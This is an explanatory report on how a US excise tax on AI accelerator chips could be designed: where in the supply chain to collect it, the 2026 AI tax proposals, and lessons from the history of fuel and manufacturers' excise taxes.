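# Excise taxes on AI accelerator chips collected at manufacture or import

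## AI chips, excise taxes and the current proposals

An AI chip excise is a tax on the specialized processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. The few companies that design, make or import these chips would pay it when a chip leaves the factory or enters the country. The United States has no such tax. Since January 2026 it has had a 25 percent tariff on a narrow range of imported AI chips, but imports for use in US data centers are exempt, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*. American politicians and economists spent much of 2026 debating how to tax AI, but their proposals mostly leave out chips.

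### From design to data center

An AI accelerator is a processor designed or mainly used for the large matrix calculations behind AI. Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers using a huge body of data. Inference means running the finished model to answer a user. Both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of the individual multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally made for video games. Google's TPU is another accelerator.

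Nvidia, a California company, designs GPUs but owns no chip factory. It sends its designs to foundries, companies that manufacture chips for others, and uses TSMC of Taiwan for its best products. TSMC prints the design onto silicon wafers over several months and cuts the wafers into separate pieces, called dies. In 2025 TSMC took in roughly 70 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue, and a larger share for the most advanced chips. Most of its leading-edge plants are in Taiwan, with some newer production in Arizona.

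The die then needs memory very close by, because a processor this fast would otherwise be idle while data arrived. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked vertically. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it, and SK Hynix sold more than half in 2025. The die and its memory stacks are then joined on a shared base in a step called advanced packaging, and TSMC does most of this work too. The accelerator is finished and has a price only after packaging. A top model sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

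Few buyers receive a bare accelerator. Assemblers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, all Taiwanese firms with plants in several countries, mount the accelerators in servers along with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Foxconn says it has about 40 percent of the AI server market. Accelerators therefore usually enter the United States already installed in servers. Hsiao counted $143.2 billion of imported computer processing units in the first half of 2026.

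The servers go into data centers. The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that run very large cloud data centers and rent AI developers much of their computing power. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) puts hyperscaler spending on data centers at roughly $700 billion for the year. Hyperscalers also design their own accelerators. By most estimates for 2025, Nvidia supplied more than half of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supplied much of the rest with chips meant mainly for their own data centers. AMD is Nvidia's main American rival in selling GPUs to any buyer. These shares change from quarter to quarter, but two or three firms do most of the business at every step before final assembly.

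### The vocabulary of a chip tax

An excise is a tax on a particular good or activity. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives tobacco, carbon emissions and gambling as the historical examples. An excise on chips would apply wherever they were made, whereas a tariff applies only to imports. A GPU that TSMC made and packaged in Arizona for an American buyer would therefore be subject to the excise but not the tariff.

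An excise tax can be specific, meaning a fixed amount per unit, or ad valorem, meaning a percentage of the price. On a $30,000 chip, a specific tax of $3,000 and an ad valorem tax of 10 percent are equal. If the price drops to $20,000, the specific tax is still $3,000, but the ad valorem tax falls to $2,000.

The company that the law requires to send in the money is the remitter. It may or may not be the one that ends up poorer. Economists use the word incidence for the division of a tax's real cost among sellers, buyers and the buyers' own customers. Suppose Nvidia sells a chip to a cloud company for $30,000, and Congress imposes a $3,000 tax that Nvidia must send in. Nvidia raises its price to $32,000, pays the Treasury $3,000 and keeps $29,000. Nvidia has remitted the whole tax and borne $1,000 of it. The cloud company, which never files a form, has borne the other $2,000. The buyer's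 price rose by 67 cents for each dollar of tax, and that ratio is the pass-through. The cloud company may then recover some of its $2,000 from the AI developers who rent the chip. (The figures are invented. How the cost would really divide depends on how the chip market works.)

### What the 2026 proposals would tax

A chip excise is due once, before the chip is used. A $3,000 excise comes to about 7 cents an hour if the chip runs continuously for five years, or about 14 cents per hour of use if it is idle half the time. With a tax on computing time, the owner would owe nothing for idle hours. Unlike an excise on new chips, it would also apply to chips that are already installed.

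Much of the 2026 debate was about a "compute tax", a term people used loosely. Andrew Yang, the former presidential candidate, wants a tax on computing power, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes the idea. Yang wanted the revenue to go directly to ordinary people rather than into the general budget. Simon Johnson, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, supported a compute tax as a way to slow automation in a May *Wall Street Journal* article. The economist Anton Korinek told the *Journal* that six months earlier one heard of the idea "only in very select circles". PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), which summarizes the article with Johnson's remarks, describes two versions of the tax. Either data center operators pay it, or businesses and consumers pay according to how much AI processing they use, so neither version taxes the chip's maker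 or importer.

The version that charges users would tax tokens, the small units of text or other data that a model reads and writes. Representative Greg Casar of Texas put this into a bill, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, in August. Leddy explains in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that the bill's rate would depend on the national unemployment rate. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Tom Steyer, then a candidate for governor of California, had already suggested token taxes. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin objects that nobody can reliably define a token. Chips are physical objects that can be counted, though deciding which ones are AI chips is also a problem.

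Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts called for an excise on the energy that data centers use, with bigger data centers paying more, alongside a wealth tax and a stronger minimum tax on large corporations (Warren 2026, in *Warren for TIME*). She gave no rate. Leddy reports that a bill from Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity, and that Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. This is a specific tax, and a light one compared with the $3,000 example. An accelerator drawing one kilowatt around the clock for five years would use 43,800 kilowatt-hours, and the tax would be $438, not counting the power for cooling and the rest of the server.

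Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, has the most developed of the congressional plans. The committee staff's August white paper proposes a tax at a "low single-digit rate" on the gross receipts of companies that operate data centers in the United States. Gross receipts are total sales before costs are subtracted, so the tax takes a larger share of profit from companies with thinner margins. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, gives the example of a 4 percent rate, which would take 40 percent of the profit of a company that keeps $10 of every $100 in sales and 200 percent of the profit of one that keeps $2.

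Any AI tax has to deal with companies that run their own AI services in their own data centers. These companies don't sell the computing, so there are no receipts to tax. The white paper by Wyden's staff proposes a "deemed minimum" to address this. The largest operators, perhaps those with more than $25 billion in data center assets, would pay tax on their actual receipts or on an amount calculated from their costs, whichever is greater. The same rule would cover any data center that sells more than half its services to one very large customer. The formula would include rent, wages, electricity, a profit markup and a portion of the cost of buildings and equipment. Because accelerators count as equipment, the price of chips would indirectly enter the tax base for the biggest companies.

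Wyden's plan would also change how companies deduct the cost of chips. Under current law, bonus depreciation lets a company deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year it buys it. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, a $30,000 chip cuts that year's tax bill by $6,300. Wyden would end bonus depreciation for new data centers, and a July bill from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia would end it for many AI data centers. The buyer would still get the $6,300, but over several years. Lautz and colleagues, who oppose both plans, estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, nearly all of it in the first six, because it mostly makes tax payments come earlier. Wyden released draft bill text on October 23, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

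The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in June, would make large AI companies pay a one-time tax in their own shares, which would go into a public fund. The design comes from *Sharing the Algorithm*, by two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona has proposed an "AI Horizon Fund" with contributions from technology companies, but has not settled whether the contributions would be a tax. Kelly told Bloomberg Tax only that a tax was possible, according to the Bloomberg Government article.

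Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are unprofitable. A chip excise would be due whether or not any company involved made a profit.

The published record appears to contain no proposal for an excise tax on the accelerators themselves, though one may well have gone unnoticed. Ramzanali's October catalog, which ranges from water fees to robotaxi taxes, lists two chip taxes: a tax on computer equipment, and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. It lists data center operators, importers and exporters as the payers, but not manufacturers. The closest proposal in Congress may be in an earlier report by Sanders, who, according to the Tax Foundation, favors excise taxes on "automating technology". That phrase could cover chips, but it is aimed at machinery and software that replace workers. One likely reason for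 the gap is that economists who are open to taxing AI often want to tax it further downstream. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), for instance, separates final AI services from investment in productive capital, which includes chips.

### Three purposes

People who want to tax AI want different things from the tax, and a chip excise could serve any of three purposes.

The most common reason for these taxes is to raise revenue. Warren would spend it on health care, education and a jobs guarantee, and Wyden on workers whom AI displaces. Both plans reflect the worry that AI will shift income away from wages, and Ramzanali points out that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor. Faivre and Cen add that the money could pay for regulators with the staff and expertise to oversee AI.

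Another purpose is to slow AI down. Johnson wants to slow automation, while people who worry about the most powerful models would use the tax to make the largest training runs more expensive. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota opposes an AI tax because he expects it to slow AI down. "If you start to tax it, you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere," he said in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).

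The third purpose is to correct harms. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that when an activity harms outsiders, a tax equal to the harm makes the people responsible take it into account. Faivre and Cen apply this to the higher electricity and water bills of households near data centers, among other harms. The right tax on a chip would equal the damage that one more accelerator does to other people over its working life, though it may not be possible to estimate that damage.

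The purpose of the tax affects its design because it determines what counts as success. If buyers halved their orders because of a chip excise, an official counting on the revenue would be disappointed, while someone who wanted to slow AI would consider it a success. Someone trying to price the harm would first ask whether the rate matched the damage.

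## Where in the supply chain to collect the tax

Congress could collect the tax on an accelerator from the foundry, the memory maker, the chip designer, the server assembler, the importer or the data-center owner. These stages of the supply chain differ in how many companies they involve, whether American law reaches those companies, and how much of the chip's value the companies handle.

An accelerator's value grows severalfold along the supply chain. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the production cost of one recent Nvidia accelerator: about $900 for the processor dies, $2,900 for memory, $1,100 for packaging, and another $1,000 or so for dies and memory ruined by packaging faults. Nvidia sells the chip for $30,000 to $40,000. A GB300 NVL72, a cabinet-sized server with 72 accelerators of the same generation, costs a hyperscaler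 about $4 million, according to Morgan Stanley estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. That is roughly $55,600 per accelerator, including the server's ordinary processors, networking and cooling.

The table compares the six points for a US tax. The counts are rough estimates.

| Collection point | Taxpayers | Jurisdiction | Records | Value per accelerator | Main route of escape |
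|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 2 or 3 | Mostly Taiwan; the US for plants in Arizona | Wafer orders and shipments | About $900, before packaging | Make the chip outside the US |
| Memory maker | 3 | Mostly South Korea; the US for some of Micron | Invoices for memory stacks | About $2,900 | Deliver the memory to a packaging plant abroad |
| Chip designer | 5 to 10 large ones | Mostly the US | Sales by model and customer, audited accounts | $30,000 to $40,000 | Make the sale abroad, through a foreign subsidiary |
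| Importer | Dozens of large ones | The US | Customs entries | $30,000 to $40,000 for the chip, about $55,600 for its share of a server | Misdescribe the shipment, or install the chip abroad |
| Server assembler | 10 to 20 large ones | Mexico, Taiwan, Vietnam, the US and others | Parts lists and serial numbers | About $55,600 | Assemble in another country |
| Data-center owner | About 10 large ones, perhaps thousands in all | The US, for sites on its soil | Equipment registers and depreciation schedules | About $55,600, plus the building | Build abroad, or fail to file |

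Foundry production is so concentrated that Taiwan's government could tax most of the world's best accelerators by taxing one company, TSMC. Its nearest rival, Samsung, took only 5.9 percent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). The US government has no such power over a factory in Taiwan. It would face the same difficulty with the memory makers, although memory would be a larger tax base. Epoch AI estimates that memory accounted for 63 percent of spending on AI chip components in late 2025, against 13 percent for the processor dies.

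Designers keep the best records. Nvidia, for example, knows the model, price and buyer of everything it sells. But a sale from Nvidia to an assembler in Mexico takes place outside the United States. Congress could tax American designers on their worldwide sales, but that would also tax chips headed for Europe and Japan and give foreign designers an advantage there. A designer that keeps its chips for its own data centers, as Google mostly does, has no sale to report.

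In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) describe assembly as by far the hardest stage of the hardware chain to trace, because a server has thousands of parts and the work is spread over many countries. They list Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo and Supermicro as assemblers, along with contract manufacturers like Foxconn.

The main advantage of taxing data-center owners is that the tax would apply wherever the chip came from. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 65 percent of the world's cloud market, but many other companies run private data centers, and each would have to file. Some AI tax proposals already rely on cloud companies to collect the tax. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of token taxes, proposes that they count the tokens other companies' models process on their machines and report the tax to the government, which builds on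 existing billing systems. For a chip excise, owners would have to report hardware instead, and the government would have to check it in data centers across the country.

### What the fuel tax showed about small numbers

The federal gasoline tax is the best American evidence on where to collect an excise tax, because Congress moved collection down the supply chain, came to regret it, and moved it back up.

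Before 1959, refiners and importers owed the tax when they sold gasoline to a wholesaler, and the wholesaler had to reimburse them before it had sold any fuel. But oil companies with their own distribution owed nothing until they sold to a dealer. To remove this advantage, Congress let wholesalers register with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) as "producers". Registered firms could buy gasoline, and resell it to one another, without tax. Whoever sold it to an unregistered buyer owed the tax.

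By the 1980s criminals were exploiting the weakness, as the U.S. Treasury's *Report to the Congress on Evasion of the Federal Gasoline Excise Tax* (1987) describes. In a "daisy chain", a group of registered companies sold the same gasoline to one another on paper while the fuel itself went straight to the real buyer. The last company charged the buyer a price that supposedly included the tax, kept the tax and disappeared. Some of these companies were just post office boxes. By the time an auditor had followed the paperwork, drivers had burned the fuel and there was nobody to collect from. One witness told a House subcommittee that he had made $8 million a week this way with an organized crime family, and that he couldn't have done it if the tax had been due at the refinery.

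The Treasury estimated that gasoline tax evasion lost the government about $250 million a year, including $100 million from organized schemes. Audits were recovering little of it. The IRS examined 2,411 gasoline tax returns for fiscal 1986, about 7 percent of the total, and proposed $36 million in adjustments and penalties. From January 1988, the tax was due when gasoline left the refinery or a registered storage terminal. This cut the number of taxpayers from about 8,200 to between 200 and 300, and the Treasury expected it to stop about 80 percent of the evasion.

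That was a forecast, but the results for diesel came later. In 1993 Congress passed a law that moved the diesel tax from wholesalers to terminals, starting in January 1994. GAO's *Diesel Fuel Excise Tax Change* (1996), by Congress's audit office, reports that collections rose by $1.2 billion, or 22.5 percent, in the first year, excluding the effect of a rate increase. Highway use rose by only about 2 percent. The Treasury attributed $600 million to $700 million of the increase to better compliance. The same law also required terminals to dye untaxed diesel red so that inspectors could spot it in a truck's tank. The dye must have caused some of the increase, so these figures don't isolate the effect of moving the collection point.

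State diesel taxes allow a cleaner test, because states moved their collection points in different years. Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues (2013), in *Do the Laws of Tax Incidence Hold?*, found that states collected more when distributors or their suppliers sent in the tax than when filling stations did. More of the tax also showed up in the pump price, apparently because fewer evaders were undercutting honest sellers. They argue that collecting from fewer companies helps because monitoring each one has a fixed cost, which makes it expensive to watch thousands that each owe a little. *Revenue Impact of Diesel Fuel Dyeing* estimates that, even with fewer companies to monitor, audits and prosecutions cost 5 to 10 cents for each dollar they recovered.

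The big saving came from removing thousands of small taxpayers, but a chip tax collected from designers, importers and large assemblers would never include them. Moving the tax from eight designers to three foundries would save the IRS very little, so the small number of foundries is a weak reason to collect it there. The stage to avoid is the one where resellers and small data-center owners start to outnumber other taxpayers.

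Collecting early also adds a financing cost, because someone has to cover the tax until the final customer pays. When the IRS considered moving the gasoline tax from the terminal to the refinery, the oil industry's trade association put this cost at $100 million a year, and GAO's *Status of Efforts to Curb Motor Fuel Tax Evasion* (1992) could not establish that the gain would exceed it. The cost looks tolerable for accelerators. If a company pays $3,500 in tax three months before its customer pays, and borrows at 8 percent, the interest is $70 on a chip that sells for about $35,000.

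### Taxing chips made abroad

A US excise on domestic manufacture alone would miss everything TSMC makes in Taiwan, so the small number of manufacturers helps less than it seems to. The CCIA, the tech industry's trade association, estimates that 80 percent of the computing equipment in US data centers is imported, according to The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. The CCIA opposes chip tariffs, and its estimate is not a customs count. A manufacturing tax may catch less than the other 20 percent, because that share presumably includes servers that American assemblers build around foreign chips. A tax on only US-made chips would raise little and would penalize TSMC for building in Arizona.

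The importer therefore has to pay most of the tax. A jurisdiction that doesn't make a product can still tax it effectively if it controls the product's entry, as New York did with gasoline. The state has no refineries, so in 1985 it began charging its fuel tax when gasoline first entered the state, and collections rose by about a fifth in the first year, according to GAO.

A domestic producer owes the federal gasoline tax when gasoline leaves the refinery or terminal, and an importer owes it when gasoline leaves customs custody. Texas taxes diesel when it leaves a terminal or is imported into the state, according to the Texas Comptroller's *Diesel Fuel*. Congress also taxed both manufacturers and importers in its 1932 excises on cars, radios and other goods.

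The company that owns a finished accelerator at a US packaging plant would owe the tax when the chip left the plant. An importer would owe the same tax when an accelerator cleared customs, either loose or inside a server. If TSMC fabricates and packages a chip in Arizona, the chip's owner pays. If TSMC fabricates the chip in Arizona but packages it in Taiwan, the importer pays when it comes back. If the whole chip comes from Taiwan and Foxconn puts it in a server in Mexico, the importer of the server pays. Each chip is taxed once, as long as the law taxes only the packaged accelerator and doesn't count a US server assembler as a second manufacturer. The rates on domestic and imported chips should match, partly because trade agreements restrict charges that fall more heavily on imports.

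The importer's half of the tax needs to cover accelerators inside servers as well as loose chips. Carpinelli and colleagues found that US server imports in the first nine months of 2025 came largely from Mexico and Vietnam and were worth almost twice as much as a year earlier. If the tax covered only loose chips, it would miss all the accelerators in those machines, and assemblers still working in the United States would have a reason to move abroad. An ordinary customs entry gives the value of a server but not necessarily the number and model of the accelerators in it, so the importer would have to declare them, and customs could compare the declarations with Nvidia's sales records. Neither half of the tax would apply to a chip that an American company installed in Canada and used over the internet.

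### Ten percent at three stages

The same tax rate raises very different amounts at different stages of the supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC charges about $17,000 for a wafer of the type used for the B200. Each B200 needs two very large dies, and many dies on a wafer are defective, so a wafer supplies about 19 accelerators, at a wafer cost of about $900 each. A 10 percent tax on the wafer is $1,700, or about $90 per accelerator. The tax per accelerator also depends on the share of dies that work. If 40 percent worked instead of about 60 percent, it would be about $135.

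A 10 percent tax on the packaged accelerator is $3,500 at a price of $35,000, the middle of the reported range. On the finished server, at $55,600 per accelerator, it is $5,560. The last column of the table shows what happens if the government charges 10 percent at all three stages and each seller adds the tax it has paid to its price, with no extra markup.

| Stage | Price per accelerator before tax | Tax if charged only here | Tax if charged at every stage |
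|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer | $900 | $90 | $90 |
| Packaged accelerator | $35,000 | $3,500 | $3,509 |
| Finished server | $55,600 | $5,560 | $5,920 |
| Total | | | $9,519 |

The nominal 10 percent has become 17 percent of the server's original price. Most of the increase comes from taxing the same value repeatedly, since the processor die is taxed three times and the rest of the accelerator twice. The remaining $369 of the increase is tax on tax. A company could reduce the bill by merging with its supplier, because a transfer inside one company is not a sale. The tax would then favor big integrated firms for no good reason. Governments can prevent this by giving each seller credit for tax already paid, as a value-added tax does, but it's simpler to charge the tax only once.

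A single charge at the packaged-accelerator stage also allows a reasonable rate. To raise $3,500 per chip, a tax on the wafer would need a rate of about 390 percent. A tax on the server would need only 6.3 percent, but much of it would fall on other equipment. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* puts the accelerators at about $2.5 million of the $4 million system. In Nvidia's next generation, their share falls to almost $4 million of $7.8 million, largely because other memory and storage have become so expensive.

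Under the paired tax at a 10 percent rate, an assembler in Texas that imported a loose accelerator would pay $3,500, while the importer of a Mexican-built server would pay $5,560 if the tax applied to the whole machine. To treat them equally, the government would have to tax only the accelerator's share of the server's price, and the customs invoice may not state that share.

### Tax-free sales and exempt buyers

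Even a tax charged once needs some tax-free sales. An American company might import accelerators, build them into servers and ship the servers to Germany. If the purpose is to tax chips used in the United States, the company shouldn't have to pay. The government could either refund the tax after export or let the company register with the IRS, as it does for gasoline. A registered company would import the chips without paying and owe the tax only if it sold them to an unregistered American buyer.

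Registration saves companies from financing a tax they will get back, but every registered company is another one that can hold untaxed chips and disappear without paying. At a tax of $3,500 per chip, a shipment of 10,000 accelerators carries $35 million in unpaid tax, enough to attract fraud by shell companies. In 1987 the House approved a bill to let gasoline wholesalers buy without tax again if they posted a bond or gave other proof that they could pay. The U.S. Treasury opposed it and predicted losses of at least $60 million a year after the first year. The Treasury argued that a bond helps the government collect from a company that owes tax, but auditors still have to identify that company. California set stricter financial requirements for tax-free purchases, and only 27 distributors qualified, all refinery operators. The equivalent for chips would be to register designers, packaging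 plants and large assemblers, and to require resellers to buy chips with the tax already paid.

Exemptions based on the user cause more problems, because the company paying the tax often doesn't know who the user will be. Diesel for trucks is taxable, but nearly identical fuel for heating a house is not, and a refinery can't tell how its fuel will be used. Dyeing the exempt fuel red solved part of this. Kerosene remained a problem, since drivers blend it into diesel in winter but some home heaters need it undyed. GAO reported that taxing kerosene and refunding the tax on exempt sales could lead thousands of retailers to file claims, which the IRS would have to process and audit. The IRS had already caught several schemes involving false fuel tax refunds.

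The January 2026 tariff on AI chips has seven exemptions based on who uses the chips or how, including ones for research, startups, public-sector use and US data centers. Upstream collection is meant to avoid dealing with many small taxpayers, but an excise with the same exemptions would have to deal with them as claimants. Every university and startup would need either a certificate to buy without tax or a refund afterward, and someone would have to check that it didn't resell the chips or rent them to a company that owed the tax. Serial numbers wouldn't be enough for this check, because they don't show whose work a chip is doing. Exempting a type of chip is much cheaper to administer than exempting a type of buyer, because the importer knows the model number when the tax is due but may not know who will be using the chip a year later.

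## What earlier US excise taxes on manufactured goods showed

From 1932 to 1965, the federal government taxed many manufactured goods at the factory, including computers for part of that time. The taxes began as an emergency measure in the Depression and grew during the Second World War and the Korean War, before a single law ended most of them. A similar tax on medical devices began in 2013 and lasted three years.

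### A list of goods instead of a sales tax

The Senate Finance Committee's *Revenue Bill of 1932* (1932) put the federal deficit at $903 million for 1931 and more than $2.3 billion so far in the fiscal year then under way. House leaders of both parties backed a general manufacturers' sales tax of 2.25 percent on most factory goods. On March 24, 1932, an alliance of rebels, many of them rank-and-file Democrats, struck the tax from the bill. The tax would have raised an estimated $460 million, according to the United Press Association's *Deficit Indicated*.

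The House then chose goods to tax one by one, and Congress seems to have had no principle for choosing the goods or their rates. According to Time magazine, the goods under consideration included fur coats, chewing gum, yachts and penny candy. The House expected its selected excises to raise $255 million, a little over half of what the sales tax would have raised. The Senate committee dropped refrigerators from the list and raised the rate on cars from 3 to 4 percent. The final act put refrigerators back and left the rate on cars at 3 percent.

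| Good | 1932 act | 1945 | Early 1965 | What happened in 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger cars | 3% | 7% | 10% | Cut to 7% in June, with more cuts scheduled |
| Car parts | 2% | 5% | 8% | Repealed from January 1966 |
| Tires | 2.25 cents a pound | 5 cents a pound | Taxed by weight | Kept, to pay for highways |
| Radios | 5% | 10% | 10% | Repealed in June |
| Refrigerators | 5% | 10% | 5% | Repealed in June |
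| Light bulbs | None | 20% | 10% | Repealed from January 1966 |
| Business machines | None | 10% | 10% | Repealed in June |

The 1932 taxes were supposed to be temporary. The committee recommended extending them in *Extend Certain Excise Taxes and Postage Rates* (1937), and most were still in force when the war began.

Congress extended the excise taxes to business machines in 1941. The office-machine dealers' association later said the purpose was to discourage companies from making them, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Descriptive Summary and Issues of Federal Excise Taxation*, a 1948 staff report. If so, the United States has already had a tax meant to hold back the production of computing equipment. Revenue from the tax fell from $6.5 million in 1943 to $3.8 million in 1944, but the government was also restricting civilian production directly, so the drop is weak evidence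 of the tax's effect. By 1947 revenue had climbed to $25.2 million at the same 10 percent rate, partly because government purchases became taxable in 1944. Still, the tax didn't stop a market with strong demand from growing.

Excises of all kinds brought in no more than 24 percent of federal tax revenue in any year from 1928 to 1932. Their share jumped to 45 percent in fiscal 1933 and peaked at about 56 percent the next year, partly because income tax revenue had collapsed. Those figures include alcohol and tobacco, and taxes on manufactured goods alone never supplied so large a share. In 1947 the manufacturers' excises other than those on fuel and oil raised $847 million, mostly from cars, parts and tires. That was a little over 2 percent of federal taxes. The tax on business machines supplied less than a tenth of 1 percent of federal taxes.

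### What counted as a business machine

The manufacturer or importer usually owed a percentage of the price it charged. Companies could buy some parts tax-free if they planned to build them into another taxed product. A refrigerator maker, for example, paid no tax on the interior bulb, because the refrigerator's taxed price already included the bulb. A chip excise would need the same rule if Congress also taxed servers.

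Most of the trouble came from deciding which goods were taxable. Industrial fans with a direct motor drive were taxed, while belt-driven fans that did the same job were not. The tax bureau treated piston rings less than five inches across as car parts, though tractors used them too. One importer asked whether a pocket abacus worked with a stylus was an adding machine, and the IRS settled the question in *Rev. Rul. 59-263* (1959). In *Van Norman Industries Inc v. United States*, another company sued in the Court of Claims for a $138,241 refund in a dispute over car radio antennas.

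Radios posed a problem that AI chips share, because the same technology had both consumer and specialized uses. The tax covered navigation and detection receivers as well as household sets, and the government needed a special exemption for its own purchases. A 1955 bill described in the Senate Finance Committee's *Remove Manufacturers' Excise Tax From Certain Sales* (1955) limited the tax to sets "of the entertainment type", a distinction based on the product rather than the buyer.

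The most instructive dispute was about computers. IBM and Remington Rand were the two main makers of large electronic computing systems in the 1950s, and both paid the 10 percent tax on business machines. In April 1955 Remington asked the IRS whether its Univac 60 and 120 were taxable, and two days later the IRS replied by telegram that they weren't. In July IBM asked for the same ruling on its Type 604, which was identical to Remington's machines in every way that mattered. IBM marked the letter urgent, but the IRS took more than two years to answer.

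In November 1957, the IRS answered that the machines had been taxable all along. But it ended Remington's exemption only from February 1958, and it had already refunded some of the tax Remington paid before the telegram. Remington therefore owed nothing for about six years, while IBM had paid the tax on competing machines throughout. IBM sued for $13.3 million. In *International Business Machines Corporation v. the United States* (1965), a majority of the Court of Claims ruled that the IRS had abused its discretion and ordered a refund. The dissenting judge objected that IBM hadn't shown it lost a single sale.

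The refund was also complicated because IBM had passed nearly all of the tax on to its customers, and the law let it recover that money only if they consented in writing. IBM collected 3,190 consents, covering more than $11 million. It also had a claim to about $252,000 on computers it had kept for its own use. A wrong decision about one accelerator model could involve far more money. If Nvidia owed $3,500 on each chip and a comparable AMD chip were exempt, the difference on 100,000 chips would be $350 million.

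The list also became outdated. It named about 44 types of machine, including adding machines, typewriters, pencil sharpeners and "computing machines". The Senate Finance Committee's *Excise Tax Reduction Act of 1965* (1965) noted that the IRS and the courts had left many of the larger data-processing machines untaxed. Some of the most advanced computers therefore escaped a tax that still applied to office adding machines. A list of accelerator models could become outdated in the same way unless someone had the authority to update it quickly.

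### Why almost everyone wanted the taxes gone

At House hearings in 1947, many industries asked for relief. Carmakers argued that the tax was hardest on poorer households and on rural residents who needed a car. Makers of oil stoves complained that coal and wood stoves were untaxed. Office-machine dealers said their products weren't luxuries, and the stationers' association said small businesses needed adding machines to prepare their reports to the government. These witnesses stood to gain from repeal, and the staff who summarized their testimony did not check it.

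But economists made much the same case on other grounds. A tax on some products and not on close substitutes steers buyers toward the untaxed ones for no good reason. A tax on business equipment also adds to the cost of everything the equipment helps to make. According to a Tax Foundation study from the 1950s, Congress partly accepted this argument in 1951, when it exempted goods used for business from most of the manufacturers' excises. It kept the tax on business machines, although businesses bought nearly all of them.

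Johnson (1965), in *Remarks Upon Announcing Plans To Recommend a Reduction in Excise Taxes*, proposed cutting excises by about $4 billion a year. The Senate passed its version 84 to 3, according to Voteview's *89th Congress > Senate > Vote 116* (1965), and the president signed the final act on June 21. Taxes on business machines, radios, televisions, refrigerators, cameras, jewelry and many other goods ended the next day. The Senate committee expected its version to reduce federal excise revenue by $4.7 billion a year, or about 30 percent, once all the cuts took effect. Cars accounted for more than a third of that reduction.

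The committee gave several reasons. It wanted to keep a long economic expansion going, and it thought the emergencies that had justified the taxes were over. It called the taxes regressive and said they discriminated among products. Compliance was also expensive for small firms. Between 100,000 and 200,000 shops collected the retail tax on jewelry, and close to 8,000 companies made or imported taxable car parts. The committee added that the tax on business machines could discourage companies from using better equipment.

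The compliance argument hardly applies to accelerators, because an excise on them would have a few dozen large taxpayers. The regressivity argument is also weaker, because poor families don't buy data-center GPUs as they did refrigerators, though they might pay part of the tax through the price of AI services. But the objection to taxing business equipment is stronger for accelerators than it was for most goods on the old list. Businesses buy almost all accelerators, whereas by the committee's estimate they used about 65 percent of light bulbs and paid about 30 percent of the tax on car parts.

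The 1965 act scheduled the excise tax on cars to fall to 1 percent by 1969. But Congress restored the 7 percent rate in March 1966 to help pay for the Vietnam War, and repealed the tax in 1971.

### What happened to prices

The committee agreed to cut the car tax because the manufacturers had promised in writing to pass on the full reduction. The cut of three percentage points came to $75 on a car that the factory sold for $2,500. The committee worried that buyers would wait for the lower tax, so it moved most of the cuts forward from July 1 to the day after enactment. People who had bought a car since May 15 could get the three points back.

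Brownlee and Perry (1967) studied prices across the goods whose taxes Congress had cut and found that most manufacturers had lowered their prices by the full amount of the tax, though for some goods the price fell by less. Woodard and Siegelman (1967), in *Effects of the 1965 federal excise tax reduction*, found broadly similar results for automotive replacement parts, on which the 8 percent tax had ended in January 1966. John Due suggested that retail prices of electrical appliances fell by more than the tax after an earlier cut in 1954.

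Cutting a tax can lower the retail price by more than the tax when dealers add a percentage markup to a price that includes it. If a manufacturer charges $100 for an appliance plus $10 in tax, and the dealer adds 40 percent to the total, the customer pays $154. Without the tax, the customer pays $140, so removing a $10 tax saves $14. Economists call this pyramiding. General Electric told Congress in 1947 that it had absorbed the light bulb tax until 1944, when the rate rose from 5 to 20 percent. It then had its retailers charge the tax separately, because including it in the list price would have multiplied the cost to the consumer several times. Server assemblers could pyramid a chip tax in the same way. An assembler that adds 10 percent to the cost of its parts would turn a $3,500 tax into a $3,850 price increase.

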